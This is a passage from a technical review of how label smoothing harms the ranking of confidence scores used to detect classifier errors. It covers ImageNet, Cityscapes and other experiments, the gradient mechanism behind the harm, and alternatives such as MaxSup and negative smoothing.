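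The gains from FMFP do not by themselves show that flatness caused them, because SAM does not always find flat minima. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) finds that SAM reaches flatter minima than ordinary gradient descent even when it starts late in training, which is consistent with how FMFP uses it. But *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that in some convex problems SAM converges to a sharp minimum although a flat one exists.

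*SURE* (2024) nonetheless includes SAM and SWA in a larger training recipe for reliable networks, and Li and colleagues describe both FMFP and SURE as strong methods for failure prediction. FMFP trains with cross-entropy on ordinary labels, so its results don't show whether flat-minima training would also restore the ranking of a network trained with label smoothing or mixup.

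## Label smoothing in controlled training runs

Label smoothing changes the labels that a network trains on. An ordinary one-hot label gives the true class the value 1 and every other class 0. With $K$ classes and strength $\alpha$, the smoothed value for class $k$ is

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $y_k$ is the one-hot value. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, the true class gets 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001.

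The network minimises cross-entropy against these values. With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the true class's logit and the others widens, however large it gets. With a smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the softmax output equals the label. In the ten-class example, this happens when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$, and a wider gap raises the loss.

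Up to a constant, the smoothed loss for one image is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{u}\,\|\,\boldsymbol{\sigma}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and the second term measures how far the softmax output $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ is from the uniform distribution $\mathbf{u}$. Smoothing therefore weakens the influence of the true label and adds a pull towards equal probabilities.

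### A default in ImageNet recipes

Szegedy and colleagues proposed label smoothing in 2016, and it soon became a standard part of training on ImageNet. It often improves accuracy by reducing overfitting, and it is simple to use because PyTorch's cross-entropy loss has it built in. Xia and colleagues found it in the published training code for several widely used families of image classifier, including EfficientNet, DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt. It is so common that some papers, such as those on EfficientNet, don't mention it. Someone who downloads a trained network may therefore not know it was trained with label smoothing.

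Researchers tune these training recipes for accuracy, and two large benchmarks have found that some of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers rank their predictions poorly. Xia and colleagues checked a number of these classifiers and found that many had been trained with label smoothing. One of the benchmarks, by Galil and colleagues (2023), also lists label smoothing in the training of some vision transformers that rank their predictions very well. Xia and colleagues looked through the original papers and code for these apparent counterexamples and could not confirm that label smoothing was used.

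A comparison of downloaded networks can't isolate the effect of label smoothing, because the networks also differ in architecture, data augmentation and length of training. Zhu and colleagues held most of these factors constant in their CIFAR experiments, but they tested only one smoothing strength, mostly on convolutional networks. Xia and colleagues therefore trained their own networks and varied only the smoothing strength, $\alpha$.

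### The set-up

The main experiments cover two tasks. For ImageNet classification, Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a ViT-S/16 (a small vision transformer that divides each image into 16-by-16-pixel patches). For semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, they trained a DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The DeepLabV3+ used a ResNet-101 already trained on ImageNet as its backbone, the part that extracts features from the image.

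The ImageNet networks were deliberately trained with only random cropping and flipping, without the stronger augmentations that modern recipes use. Mixup and CutMix in particular would have confounded the comparison because both alter the training labels. If a network trained with mixup and label smoothing ranked its predictions badly, it would be impossible to tell which change to the labels was responsible. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when a recipe combines the two, as many do.

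A vision transformer (ViT) trained from scratch on ImageNet without strong augmentation has poor accuracy. To compensate, Xia and colleagues trained the ViT at every value of $\alpha$ with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the search for flat minima that Zhu and colleagues used in FMFP. The ViT results therefore also show whether SAM protects a network against label smoothing.

They split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at random into 10,000 for validation and 40,000 for evaluation. For Cityscapes, they used 100 images for validation and 400 for evaluation, and sampled 5,000 labelled pixels from each image, the same pixels for every network. The evaluation images therefore give two million pixel predictions, but neighbouring pixels often share the same error, so they provide much less information than two million separate images would. They used the validation images only for a repair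 that rescales the logits after training, and not to choose among networks, because they always kept the last version from training.

### Fewer errors in total, more among the confident predictions

On both tasks, label smoothing gives slightly lower selective risk than the cross-entropy baseline at high coverage, but higher risk at lower coverage. Larger values of $\alpha$ make the harm worse.

The curves cross, which shows that the problem is in the ranking. A network that makes fewer errors in total can have a higher error rate among its accepted predictions only if it places more of its errors near the top of the ranking. Xia and colleagues did not report AUROC, but their risk-coverage curves are enough to rule out lower accuracy as the cause.

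Label smoothing does the most harm when a user can tolerate very few errors. At a target selective risk of 1% on ImageNet, every network trained with label smoothing has a coverage close to zero. The user would have to reject nearly everything, even though the same network makes slightly fewer errors than the baseline when it accepts everything. Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures fit this pattern, since label smoothing did no harm there at a coverage of about 92%.

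Xia and colleagues show examples in which the smoothed ResNet-50 is confidently wrong about images with more than one reasonable label. The baseline also gets these images wrong but ranks them lower in confidence. Ambiguous labels may therefore explain part of why 1% is hard to reach, but not the difference between the networks, because both are evaluated on the same images and labels.

### A sidewalk labelled as road

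Xia and colleagues illustrate the segmentation result with one Cityscapes scene. Both the baseline and the smoothed network label part of a sidewalk as road. The baseline has low confidence in much of this region, so a system that rejected doubtful pixels could catch the mistake. The same pixels are among the smoothed network's most confident predictions, and a car that relied on those confidence scores could treat the sidewalk as road.

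In the example scenes, the baseline's confidence changes gradually across the image. The network trained with label smoothing ($\alpha = 0.2$) has large areas of high confidence, and its confidence drops suddenly near the edges of objects. When it puts an edge in the wrong place, the strip between the predicted edge and the true one can fall inside an area of high confidence. The sidewalk scene is a selected example. Ordinary training does not prevent all such mistakes, since in another scene both networks are confidently wrong about part of a median strip where the surface changes texture. The risk-coverage curve for the 400 evaluation images is stronger evidence than these scenes that label smoothing makes confident errors more common.

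### Photographs mixed with sketches

Xia and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on images unlike their training data. They added the 50,889 drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, which show the same thousand classes, to the 40,000 evaluation photographs. They accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence, or 9,088 images. A good confidence ranking should exclude most of the drawings that the network misclassifies.

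| Network | $\alpha$ | Photographs accepted | Error rate, photographs | Sketches accepted | Error rate, sketches | Error rate, all accepted (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% | 10.0% |
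| ViT-S/16 | 0 | 8,529 | 1.1% | 559 | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 1.9% | 859 | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.2 | 7,927 | 2.5% | 1,161 | 13.9% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.3 | 7,618 | 3.3% | 1,470 | 20.0% | 6.0% |

For ResNet-50, label smoothing with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 nearly triples the error rate among all accepted images. Most of the extra errors are on sketches, where misclassified accepted images rise from 74 to 296, compared with a rise from 94 to 174 on photographs.

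Xia and colleagues conclude that label smoothing makes a network relatively more confident on data that it has learned less well. The error rate among accepted sketches is better evidence for this than the larger number accepted. That number does not support the conclusion by itself, because label smoothing also lowers the overall error rate on the combined set, and a network that recognises more sketches should accept more of them. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the number of correctly classified sketches that ResNet-50 accepts rises from 1,074 to 1,370, but the number of misclassified sketches it accepts rises much faster.

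The same counts give exact points on the risk-coverage curve for photographs alone, which Xia and colleagues published only as a plot. The photographs that pass the threshold are those with the highest confidence scores among the 40,000, regardless of the sketches. The baseline ResNet-50 therefore has a selective risk of 1.2% at a coverage of 19.9%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the risk is 2.3% at a coverage of 18.6%, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ it is 3.8% at 16.8%. So on ordinary photographs too, the mildest smoothing in the experiment nearly doubles the error rate among roughly the most confident fifth of predictions. Even the baseline probably has to reject more than four fifths of the photographs to reach a risk of 1%.

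The ViT shows a milder form of the same pattern. At $\alpha = 0.1$, its error rate on accepted sketches roughly doubles, while ResNet-50's nearly triples. Every ViT in the table was trained with SAM, so SAM alone does not prevent the harm. SAM may have reduced the harm, but there is no ViT trained without it for comparison, and the two networks also differ in architecture, optimiser and length of training.

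### Smaller images, tables and film reviews

Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with other kinds of data. When they trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, label smoothing again raised the risk at lower coverage, but this time it did not improve accuracy. This agrees with the result that Zhu and colleagues, a different group using separate code, found for a DenseNet on the same dataset.

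Two further tests used binary classification on tabular data. The first was to predict whether a telephone sales call succeeded, using the 45,211 call records in the Bank Marketing dataset. The second was to predict whether a visitor to a shopping site intends to buy, using the 12,330 visit records in Online Shoppers. The networks were small, with two hidden layers.

Xia and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.6 in this two-class experiment because a lower value would not have narrowed the gap between the two labels enough. The lowest value in the ImageNet experiments was 0.1. With two classes, smoothing returns half of the weight it removes to the true class, so an $\alpha$ of 0.1 would give labels of 0.95 and 0.05, while 0.6 gives 0.7 and 0.3.

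Label smoothing worsened AURC on both tabular datasets, although it hardly changed accuracy. The baseline networks came much closer to zero risk at low coverage. The effect of label smoothing was weaker than on images. Xia and colleagues suggest that this is because the tabular data is easier to learn, which leaves few records that the network fits badly. They trained on only 20% of the records to make the task harder and kept the rest for testing.

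They also acknowledge that these curves are noisy. The networks make few errors, so the estimated risk depends on a small number of cases, and different initial weights or a different order of the training data could change the result. This noise, the high $\alpha$ and the reduced training sets make the tabular tests weak evidence. The tests show that label smoothing can harm the ranking on tabular data, but not that it would do so at an ordinary strength with the full training data.

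In the last of the smaller tests, Xia and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text word by word, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They again used $\alpha = 0.6$. Label smoothing lowered the error rate but worsened AURC, with more errors among the most confident predictions. This matches the ImageNet results, although the network was of a different kind, the data were text instead of images, and the smoothing was much stronger.

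### Other confidence scores

All of these results use MSP to measure confidence, so the problem could in principle come from MSP itself. Xia and colleagues tested two other scores computed from the softmax output. One is the entropy, $-\sum_k \sigma_k \ln \sigma_k$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The other is the length of the probability vector, $\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$, a version of the DOCTOR score that Granese and colleagues proposed in 2021 for detecting errors.

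Label smoothing harmed all three scores to a similar degree, and MSP remained slightly better than the other two. The similarity is unsurprising because the largest probability dominates each score when the network is confident. For a softmax output of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, MSP is 0.936 and the DOCTOR score is 0.937. Switching between these scores will therefore recover little of the lost performance.

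Energy is a score for detecting inputs from unknown classes. Its confidence value is computed directly from the logits as $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is close to the max logit when one logit is much larger than the rest. Energy ranked errors much worse than MSP even for the baseline, and label smoothing also made its ranking much worse. Logit normalisation repairs much of the damage from label smoothing by using information in the logits that the softmax discards.

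### Fine-tuned language models

More recent work applies label smoothing to language models, mainly to correct overconfidence. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and smoothing spreads a little of the label's weight over all of them. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-2B on three sets of instructions, with and without smoothing at 0.1, and tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

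ECE fell in all 27 comparisons, while accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. For LLaMA3-8B fine-tuned on the Tulu3 instructions, ECE on the MMLU questions fell from 5.0% to 1.2%. The main results include accuracy and two measures of calibration error but no measure of ranking. Ranking can get worse even when ECE improves greatly, as happened with mixup in the CIFAR experiments.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, smoothed the labels only for training examples that the model already seemed to know, identified by their low loss. On the OpenBookQA science questions, this lowered the ECE of Llama3-8B from 11.2% to 2.5% and raised accuracy slightly. They too judged the method by accuracy and ECE. Their AUROC values for confidence, 0.85 and 0.77, compare a model fine-tuned on unfamiliar material with one fine-tuned on familiar material, and do not measure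 the effect of smoothing. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) likewise treats label smoothing as a remedy for overconfidence.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) comes closer to testing ranking. It tests whether a model is less certain about items on which people disagree, by correlating the entropy of the model's predictions with the disagreement among 100 human annotators. Across five smoothing settings, the correlation was between 0.446 and 0.489, about the same as the 0.487 for one-hot labels. Training on each item's mix of annotator labels raised the correlation to 0.643. Uniform smoothing changes every label by the same amount, so it gives the model no information about which items are ambiguous. However, the test only measures how uncertainty relates to human disagreement,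 and a model can be wrong about an item on which everyone agrees.

Medical imaging has a similar gap. *FusionFM* (2025) compares four large models for diagnosing eye disease, but it trains all of them with label smoothing of 0.1, following an earlier model's training recipe. Without an unsmoothed version for comparison, its results can't show how smoothing affects the confidence ranking, which a clinic might well use to decide which scans a doctor should see.

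No study seems to have measured whether label smoothing worsens the ranking of correct and wrong answers in a fine-tuned language model. For multiple-choice questions, measuring this would need no new training runs, because ECE and AUROC are both calculated from the confidence of each answer and whether it was right.

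## Why label smoothing disturbs the confidence ranking

A network that fitted its smoothed labels perfectly would rank its predictions as well as one that fitted ordinary labels perfectly. Suppose that $q_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for a given input. Averaged over the labels that such an input can have, the smoothed label for class $k$ is $(1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha/K$. A network that matched this average would have an MSP of

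$$(1-\alpha)\max_k q_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

which is a strictly increasing function of the true probability of the predicted class. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, a true probability of 0.95 becomes a confidence of 0.865, and 0.60 becomes 0.55. Confidence is lower, but the order stays the same.

The harm must therefore come from imperfect fit. Xia and colleagues point out that a network fits some parts of the data better than others, and argue that smoothing lowers confidence by different amounts depending on the fit. They support this by comparing the training gradients of the two losses.

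### The gradient on each logit

Backpropagation starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit and works backwards through the layers to the weights. Changing the logit gradients therefore affects the whole network.

For an image with true class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y.$$

Replacing the one-hot label with the smoothed one moves a share $\alpha$ of the weight from $z_y$ to the mean logit $\bar z$:

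$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - (1-\alpha)z_y - \alpha\bar z.$$

The logarithm cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, show in their proof:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = \alpha\,(z_y - \bar z).$$

Label smoothing thus adds a penalty on the gap between the true class's logit and the mean logit. The derivative of this penalty with respect to $z_k$ is the suppression gradient:

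$$\frac{\partial(\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}})}{\partial z_k} = \alpha\left(y_k - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It depends on the label alone, and not on the network's output.

MSP depends mostly on the max logit, which belongs to the predicted class. If the prediction is right, the predicted class is the true one and $y_k = 1$. If the prediction is wrong, $y_k = 0$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the thousand classes of ImageNet, the suppression gradient on the max logit is

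- $0.1 \times (1 - 0.001) = +0.0999$ when the prediction is right;
- $0.1 \times (0 - 0.001) = -0.0001$ when it is wrong.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a positive value pushes a logit down. Smoothing therefore pushes down the max logit of a correct prediction but barely affects that of a wrong one. When the prediction is wrong, the value of 0.0999 instead pushes down the logit of the true class, which is already below the max logit.

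The term $-\alpha/K$ is the same for every logit, so it does not change the softmax output. Smoothing therefore affects the probabilities only by pushing down the true class's logit with strength $\alpha$, whether or not the network predicts that class.

Xia and colleagues state their main result for an average over the possible labels, in which the true probability $q_k$ takes the place of $y_k$. If $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong, the true probability of the predicted class is $1 - P_{\text{error}}$, and the suppression gradient on the max logit is

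$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Label smoothing pushes a prediction's max logit down more strongly the more likely the prediction is to be right. The push is proportional to $\alpha$, which fits the finding that stronger smoothing does more harm on ImageNet.

### How two equally confident predictions change places

Suppose two predictions both have an MSP of 0.8, but one is right with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.60. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a thousand classes, the suppression gradient on the max logit is 0.0949 for the first and 0.0599 for the second. The prediction that is more likely to be right loses more confidence and ranks below the other.

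If confidence exactly matched the probability of error, two predictions with the same MSP would have the same $P_{\text{error}}$ and the same suppression. Smoothing can change the order only where the network gives similar confidence to predictions with different chances of being right, which is why the quality of the fit matters. Xia and colleagues describe this happening at both ends of the confidence scale. A sharp softmax output on a badly fitted input is likely to be wrong and keeps its high max logit. A flat output may belong to an input that is easier than the network's confidence implies, and smoothing lowers that confidence further.

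A small calculation shows the reversal with one-hot labels. Two images have logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes, which gives both an MSP of 0.936. The first image belongs to the first class, so the prediction is right, and the second belongs to the second class, so the prediction is wrong. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one step of size 1 against the suppression gradient has this effect:

| | Logits after the step | MSP |
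|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 3.933, 1.033, 0.033 | 0.930 |
| Wrong prediction | 4.033, 0.933, 0.033 | 0.940 |

The wrong prediction now ranks above the correct one.

This step leaves out the cross-entropy gradient, which also acts on both images and is much larger for the wrong prediction. In the second image, cross-entropy alone has a gradient of −0.953 on the true-class logit. Label smoothing changes it to −0.887, so training still corrects the error, but about 7% less strongly. For the correct prediction, smoothing changes the gradient on the max logit from −0.064 to +0.003. Cross-entropy would keep raising that logit, but with label smoothing it has already reached its target and stops rising. The suppression gradient therefore has a relative effect. It holds back the confidence of correct predictions, which would otherwise have moved further ahead of the incorrect ones, but smoothing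 doesn't train the network to be confident in its errors.

### Max logits on held-out data

Because error detection deals with new images and the gradients come from training images, Xia and colleagues looked for signs of the uneven suppression in data the networks had not trained on. They grouped predictions by MSP, using a sliding window 0.05 wide, and compared the max logits of correct and wrong predictions within each group.

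With the cross-entropy ResNet-50 on ImageNet, correct and wrong predictions with the same MSP had roughly the same distribution of max logits. With the smoothed ResNet-50, the wrong predictions had higher max logits. The difference was less clear in the vision transformer and the segmentation network, though it was clear in both at high MSP. It also appeared in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100.

Two predictions can have the same MSP and different max logits because MSP depends only on gaps between logits. Suppose there are a thousand classes, the mean logit is zero, and MSP is 0.8. If the remaining 0.2 is spread evenly over the other 999 classes, the max logit is about 8.3. If a single rival class has 0.19 and the rest share 0.01, the max logit is about 11.3. A high max logit at a given MSP can therefore indicate a close contest between two classes that both stand far above the rest. (The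 mean logit of Xia and colleagues' ResNet-50 was indeed close to zero at $\alpha = 0.2$.)

Errors often come from confusion between similar classes, but this alone doesn't explain why the label-smoothed network's max logits differ between correct and wrong predictions. A network trained with cross-entropy also confuses similar classes, yet its max logits hardly differ between the two. The comparison therefore ties the difference to the training labels.

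The test supports the mechanism indirectly. It compares predictions with equal MSP, which rank equally in confidence, so it cannot measure how far smoothing has disturbed the ranking. It does show that the max logit of a smoothed network contains information about errors that MSP discards, and logit normalisation uses this information to recover part of the ranking. The result also helps explain why the energy score, which depends mainly on the max logit, ranks errors so badly after smoothing. A higher max logit raises the energy confidence score, and at equal MSP, errors have the higher max logits.

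### When nearly every training prediction is right

These experiments support the step from training gradients to unseen data, but they do not prove it. The gradient formula also compares the two losses at the same logits, whereas the two networks have different weights soon after training starts. The formula therefore gives the direction of smoothing's influence but not the size of its final effect.

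A harder problem for the explanation is that many networks fit almost all their training images. If every training prediction is right, the suppression gradient on every max logit is the same, $\alpha(1 - 1/K)$, and there are no wrong predictions to treat differently. The version with $P_{\text{error}}$ does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the training loss approximates the average loss over the whole data distribution. That assumption fails when a network has memorised the label of each image.

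Some evidence is consistent with the idea that smoothing does more harm when a network fits its training data imperfectly. Smoothing did less harm on the tabular datasets, which Xia and colleagues attribute to their being easier to learn. In their ImageNet-Sketch test, accepted errors also increased most on drawings, which the networks had not trained on. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, smoothing lowered ResNet110's AUROC by 8.87 points on CIFAR-10 and by only 2.15 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 is the easier dataset and should leave fewer training errors, so the number of errors at the end of training cannot be the whole explanation.

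The imbalance could still matter early in training, when the network makes many mistakes, and have a lasting effect on its features. Nobody seems to have tested this, for instance by turning smoothing on only after the network had fitted the training set. Smoothing could also harm the ranking through correct predictions alone, by making the network's internal representations of different images too similar. The work on feature clustering discussed below bears on this possibility.

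### Smoothing with a negative strength

A positive $\alpha$ suppresses the max logit more when the prediction is correct, so a negative $\alpha$ should do the reverse. With $\alpha = -0.1$ and a thousand classes, the suppression gradient on the max logit is −0.0999 for a correct prediction and +0.0001 for a wrong one, so training pushes the max logit of correct predictions further up.

Wei, Liu and colleagues proposed negative smoothing for a different purpose, learning from data with wrong labels, in *To Smooth or Not?* (2021). They give the example of an image labelled "dog", with "cat" and "deer" as the other classes. For $\alpha = -0.3$, the label becomes 1.2 for dog and −0.1 for each of the others. The loss is then

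$$-1.2\ln\sigma_{\text{dog}} + 0.1\ln\sigma_{\text{cat}} + 0.1\ln\sigma_{\text{deer}}.$$

This loss has no minimum, because the network can always lower it by becoming more certain. As the probabilities of cat and deer approach zero, their logarithms go to minus infinity, while the dog term only approaches zero. When cat and deer each have a probability of 0.001, the loss is about −1.38, and at one millionth each it is about −2.76.

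The gradient on each logit is the softmax output minus the label, so it can't reach zero when the label is 1.2 or −0.1, because no softmax output can equal those values. Even when the network is practically certain of "dog", the gradient on that logit is still about −0.2. With ordinary smoothing, the gradient is zero when the output equals the label.

Xia and colleagues suggest that this explains why users of the published code reported unstable training. When the researchers tried the code, their runs were also too unstable for an experiment, so it is still unknown whether negative smoothing would improve the confidence ranking.

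### Penalising the largest logit instead

MaxSup, short for Max Suppression, keeps the positive penalty and changes the logit to which it applies. Zhou and colleagues start by splitting the penalty $\alpha(z_y - \bar z)$ according to which logits lie below the true class's logit and which lie above it:

$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_m < z_y}(z_y - z_m) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_n > z_y}(z_y - z_n).$$

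The first sum is positive, and minimising it narrows the gap between the true class and the classes ranked below it. Zhou and colleagues call this regularisation because it restrains confidence. The second sum is zero for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. When the prediction is wrong, minimising this sum widens the gap between the true class and the classes ranked above it, an effect they call error amplification.

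For the wrong prediction with logits 4, 1 and 0, the first sum is 0.033 and the second is −0.1. Raising the wrong logit from 4 to 5 lowers the second sum to −0.133, so this part of the loss pushes the model towards the larger mistake. But the ordinary cross-entropy loss rises by about 0.96, which far outweighs the fall of 0.033. The name "error amplification" is therefore accurate only relative to cross-entropy training.

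To see which term matters, Zhou and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, DeiT-Small, on ImageNet without mixup or CutMix. Accuracy was 74.21% without smoothing and 75.91% with it. The regularisation term alone gave 75.98%, and the error-amplification term alone gave 73.63%. They conclude that the whole benefit of smoothing comes from the regularisation term.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the harm in ordinary smoothing. In the ablation, Zhou and colleagues divided each sum by the number of logits in it, whereas label smoothing divides both by $K$. When only one of a thousand classes has a higher logit than the true class, this makes the error-amplification term a thousand times as strong as in label smoothing. Removing the term raised accuracy by only 0.07 points over label smoothing, less than the standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.26 they report for repeated DeiT-Small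 runs.

The gradient also shows that the second sum is usually a minor part of the problem on ImageNet. When a prediction is wrong and the true class ranks second, smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$ pushes down the true class's logit with a strength of 0.0999, of which 0.0998 comes from the regularisation term and 0.0001 from error amplification. Most of the harm arises because the regularisation term restrains the true class when it should restrain the predicted one. Zhou and colleagues list this as a separate fault, "inconsistent regularization", and Xia and colleagues describe the same imbalance.

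MaxSup corrects that fault. It adds to the cross-entropy loss

$$\alpha\,(z_{\max} - \bar z),$$

which equals the label-smoothing penalty when the prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, the push of 0.0999 falls on the max logit, and the true class's logit gets a tiny push upwards. For the two images with logits 4, 1 and 0, one step against the gradient of this penalty lowers MSP from 0.936 to 0.930 in both cases, so neither prediction overtakes the other. The penalty cannot be negative, since the largest logit is never below the mean, and the total loss therefore has a lower bound, unlike that of negative smoothing.

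Zhou and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet, and all four were more accurate with MaxSup than with label smoothing. ResNet-50 gained 0.78 points, from 76.91% to 77.69%, with standard deviations of about 0.1. Its gain shrank to 0.43 points with a shorter schedule of 90 epochs. MaxSup also improved DeiT-Small by 0.41 points, and pretraining with MaxSup gave slightly better results on a segmentation task. It added no measurable training time.

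The MaxSup results include no measure of error detection, such as AUROC, AURC or a risk-coverage curve. The nearest measurements are calibration results on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with added noise, blur and other damage. ECE was 0.145 with MaxSup, 0.158 with label smoothing and 0.260 with cross-entropy, while label smoothing had the best negative log-likelihood. Neither metric isolates how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones.

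MaxSup is still worth testing for selective classification because its extra gradient on the max logit is $\alpha(1 - 1/K)$ for every prediction, regardless of $P_{\text{error}}$. If the uneven suppression causes most of the harm, a network trained with MaxSup should have nearly the same confidence ranking as one trained with cross-entropy, without any correction afterwards. If the network fits its training set completely, however, MaxSup and label smoothing have identical gradients, and any remaining harm would have to come from their effect on correct predictions.

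### Tight clusters of features

A classifier's last layer computes the logits from a feature vector. Label smoothing draws the feature vectors of each class closer together, which Zhou and colleagues call representation collapse and consider a second kind of damage. They object that Xia and colleagues address overconfidence but not this collapse.

They measured the average distance between the features of images in the same class, and a separation score $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of that distance to the average distance between all images. They also froze the features of networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a new linear classifier to them for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 and feature measures for the ImageNet validation images. The logit penalty is an older method that shrinks the whole logit vector.

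| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Distance within classes | $R^2$ | Transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.41% | 0.331 | 0.445 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 76.91% | 0.254 | 0.461 | 74.6% |
| MaxSup | 77.69% | 0.300 | 0.497 | 81.0% |
| Logit penalty | 76.73% | 0.314 | 0.602 | 72.4% |

Label smoothing shrinks the distance within classes by about 23%, and MaxSup by about 9%. The two penalties are the same for correct predictions, so the difference must start with the images that the network misclassified during training. At least on ImageNet, some of label smoothing's extra compression therefore comes from how it treats errors, which links the clustering to the uneven suppression.

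However, distance within classes is a poor predictor of how well the features transfer. The logit penalty leaves larger distances than MaxSup on the validation images, but has the lowest transfer accuracy of the four. The size of the transfer loss also depends on how the new classifier is fitted. When Zhou and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for that classifier, label smoothing reached 90.14% on CIFAR-10 and cross-entropy reached 91.74%, a gap of 1.6 points compared with 6.8 in the table.

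In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) studied the clustering as a case of neural collapse, which appears when training continues after the training error has almost vanished. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means spread out until every pair is equally far apart. Guo and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and another small image dataset for 800 epochs, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and no data augmentation. The features collapsed under both plain cross-entropy and label smoothing, but faster and further under label smoothing.

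They explain this by how each loss treats the classes other than the true one. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, not on how the rest is divided. The smoothed loss also includes the logarithms of the other probabilities, and for a given sum of those probabilities, it is lowest when they are all equal. It therefore encourages the model to give a photograph of a husky the same logit for "wolf" as for "teapot". This favours evenly spaced class means and removes information about which other class the image resembles.

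Tight clusters could harm error detection even when every training prediction is right. When a network places an atypical new image in the wrong cluster, the image may lie far from the centre and get low confidence if the clusters are loose. But if the network has learned to map nearly everything to a few tight clusters, the same image may land close to the centre and get almost the same confidence as a correct prediction. Guo and colleagues report that excessive clustering can make a network overconfident in wrong predictions.

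Guo and colleagues also report better calibration under label smoothing, even though it produces tighter clusters. They attribute the better calibration to smaller weights and features, which lower confidence overall. Their analysis concerns calibration, so it gives no estimate of how much of the decline in ranking quality comes from clustering.

### What clustering does in a linear classifier

The theory in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) shows that clustering need not harm the ranking. It covers any loss that combines cross-entropy with a convex penalty on the logits, including label smoothing. The paper mostly considers a linear classifier with two classes and fixed features.

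Without the penalty, the loss on each example keeps falling as its logit grows. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, training pushes the logits towards infinity and finds the boundary with the widest margin. The penalty gives each example a finite best logit $z^*$, and training then moves all the logits as close to $z^*$ as possible. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the logits, with signs set so that correct predictions are positive. For Gaussian data, Beck and colleagues prove that the best weights minimise $\sigma/\mu$. These weights point in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates two groups as far as possible relative to the spread within them.

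With more than two classes, each class has one target vector, in which its own logit is high and all the others are equal. These vectors form the corners of a symmetric figure, much like the class means in neural collapse. Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in trained networks, and Beck and colleagues derive it from the shape of the loss.

When two equally common Gaussian classes have the same covariance, the log-odds between them are proportional to an input's position along Fisher's direction. The absolute value of the logit then orders inputs exactly by their true probability of error, which makes it an optimal score by Chow's rule. In this simple model, pulling the logits towards a common target gives the correct ordering, so it does not harm error detection.

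The model also cannot explain harm that grows with $\alpha$. In the Gaussian case, the strength of the penalty changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. Multiplying every logit by the same number leaves the order of a two-class linear classifier's confidence scores unchanged, so the ranking would be the same for every positive $\alpha$. On ImageNet, however, Xia and colleagues found that the ranking got steadily worse as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

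Beck and colleagues tested their predictions by training only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on frozen features. Accuracy rose sharply when they added a small penalty and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. They did not measure error detection, and they name training the features together with the classifier as the main open problem. A clustering explanation of the worse ranking would have to cover that case, because a deep network can reshape its features until even difficult training images reach the target, which does not guarantee that difficult test images will stay apart from easy ones.

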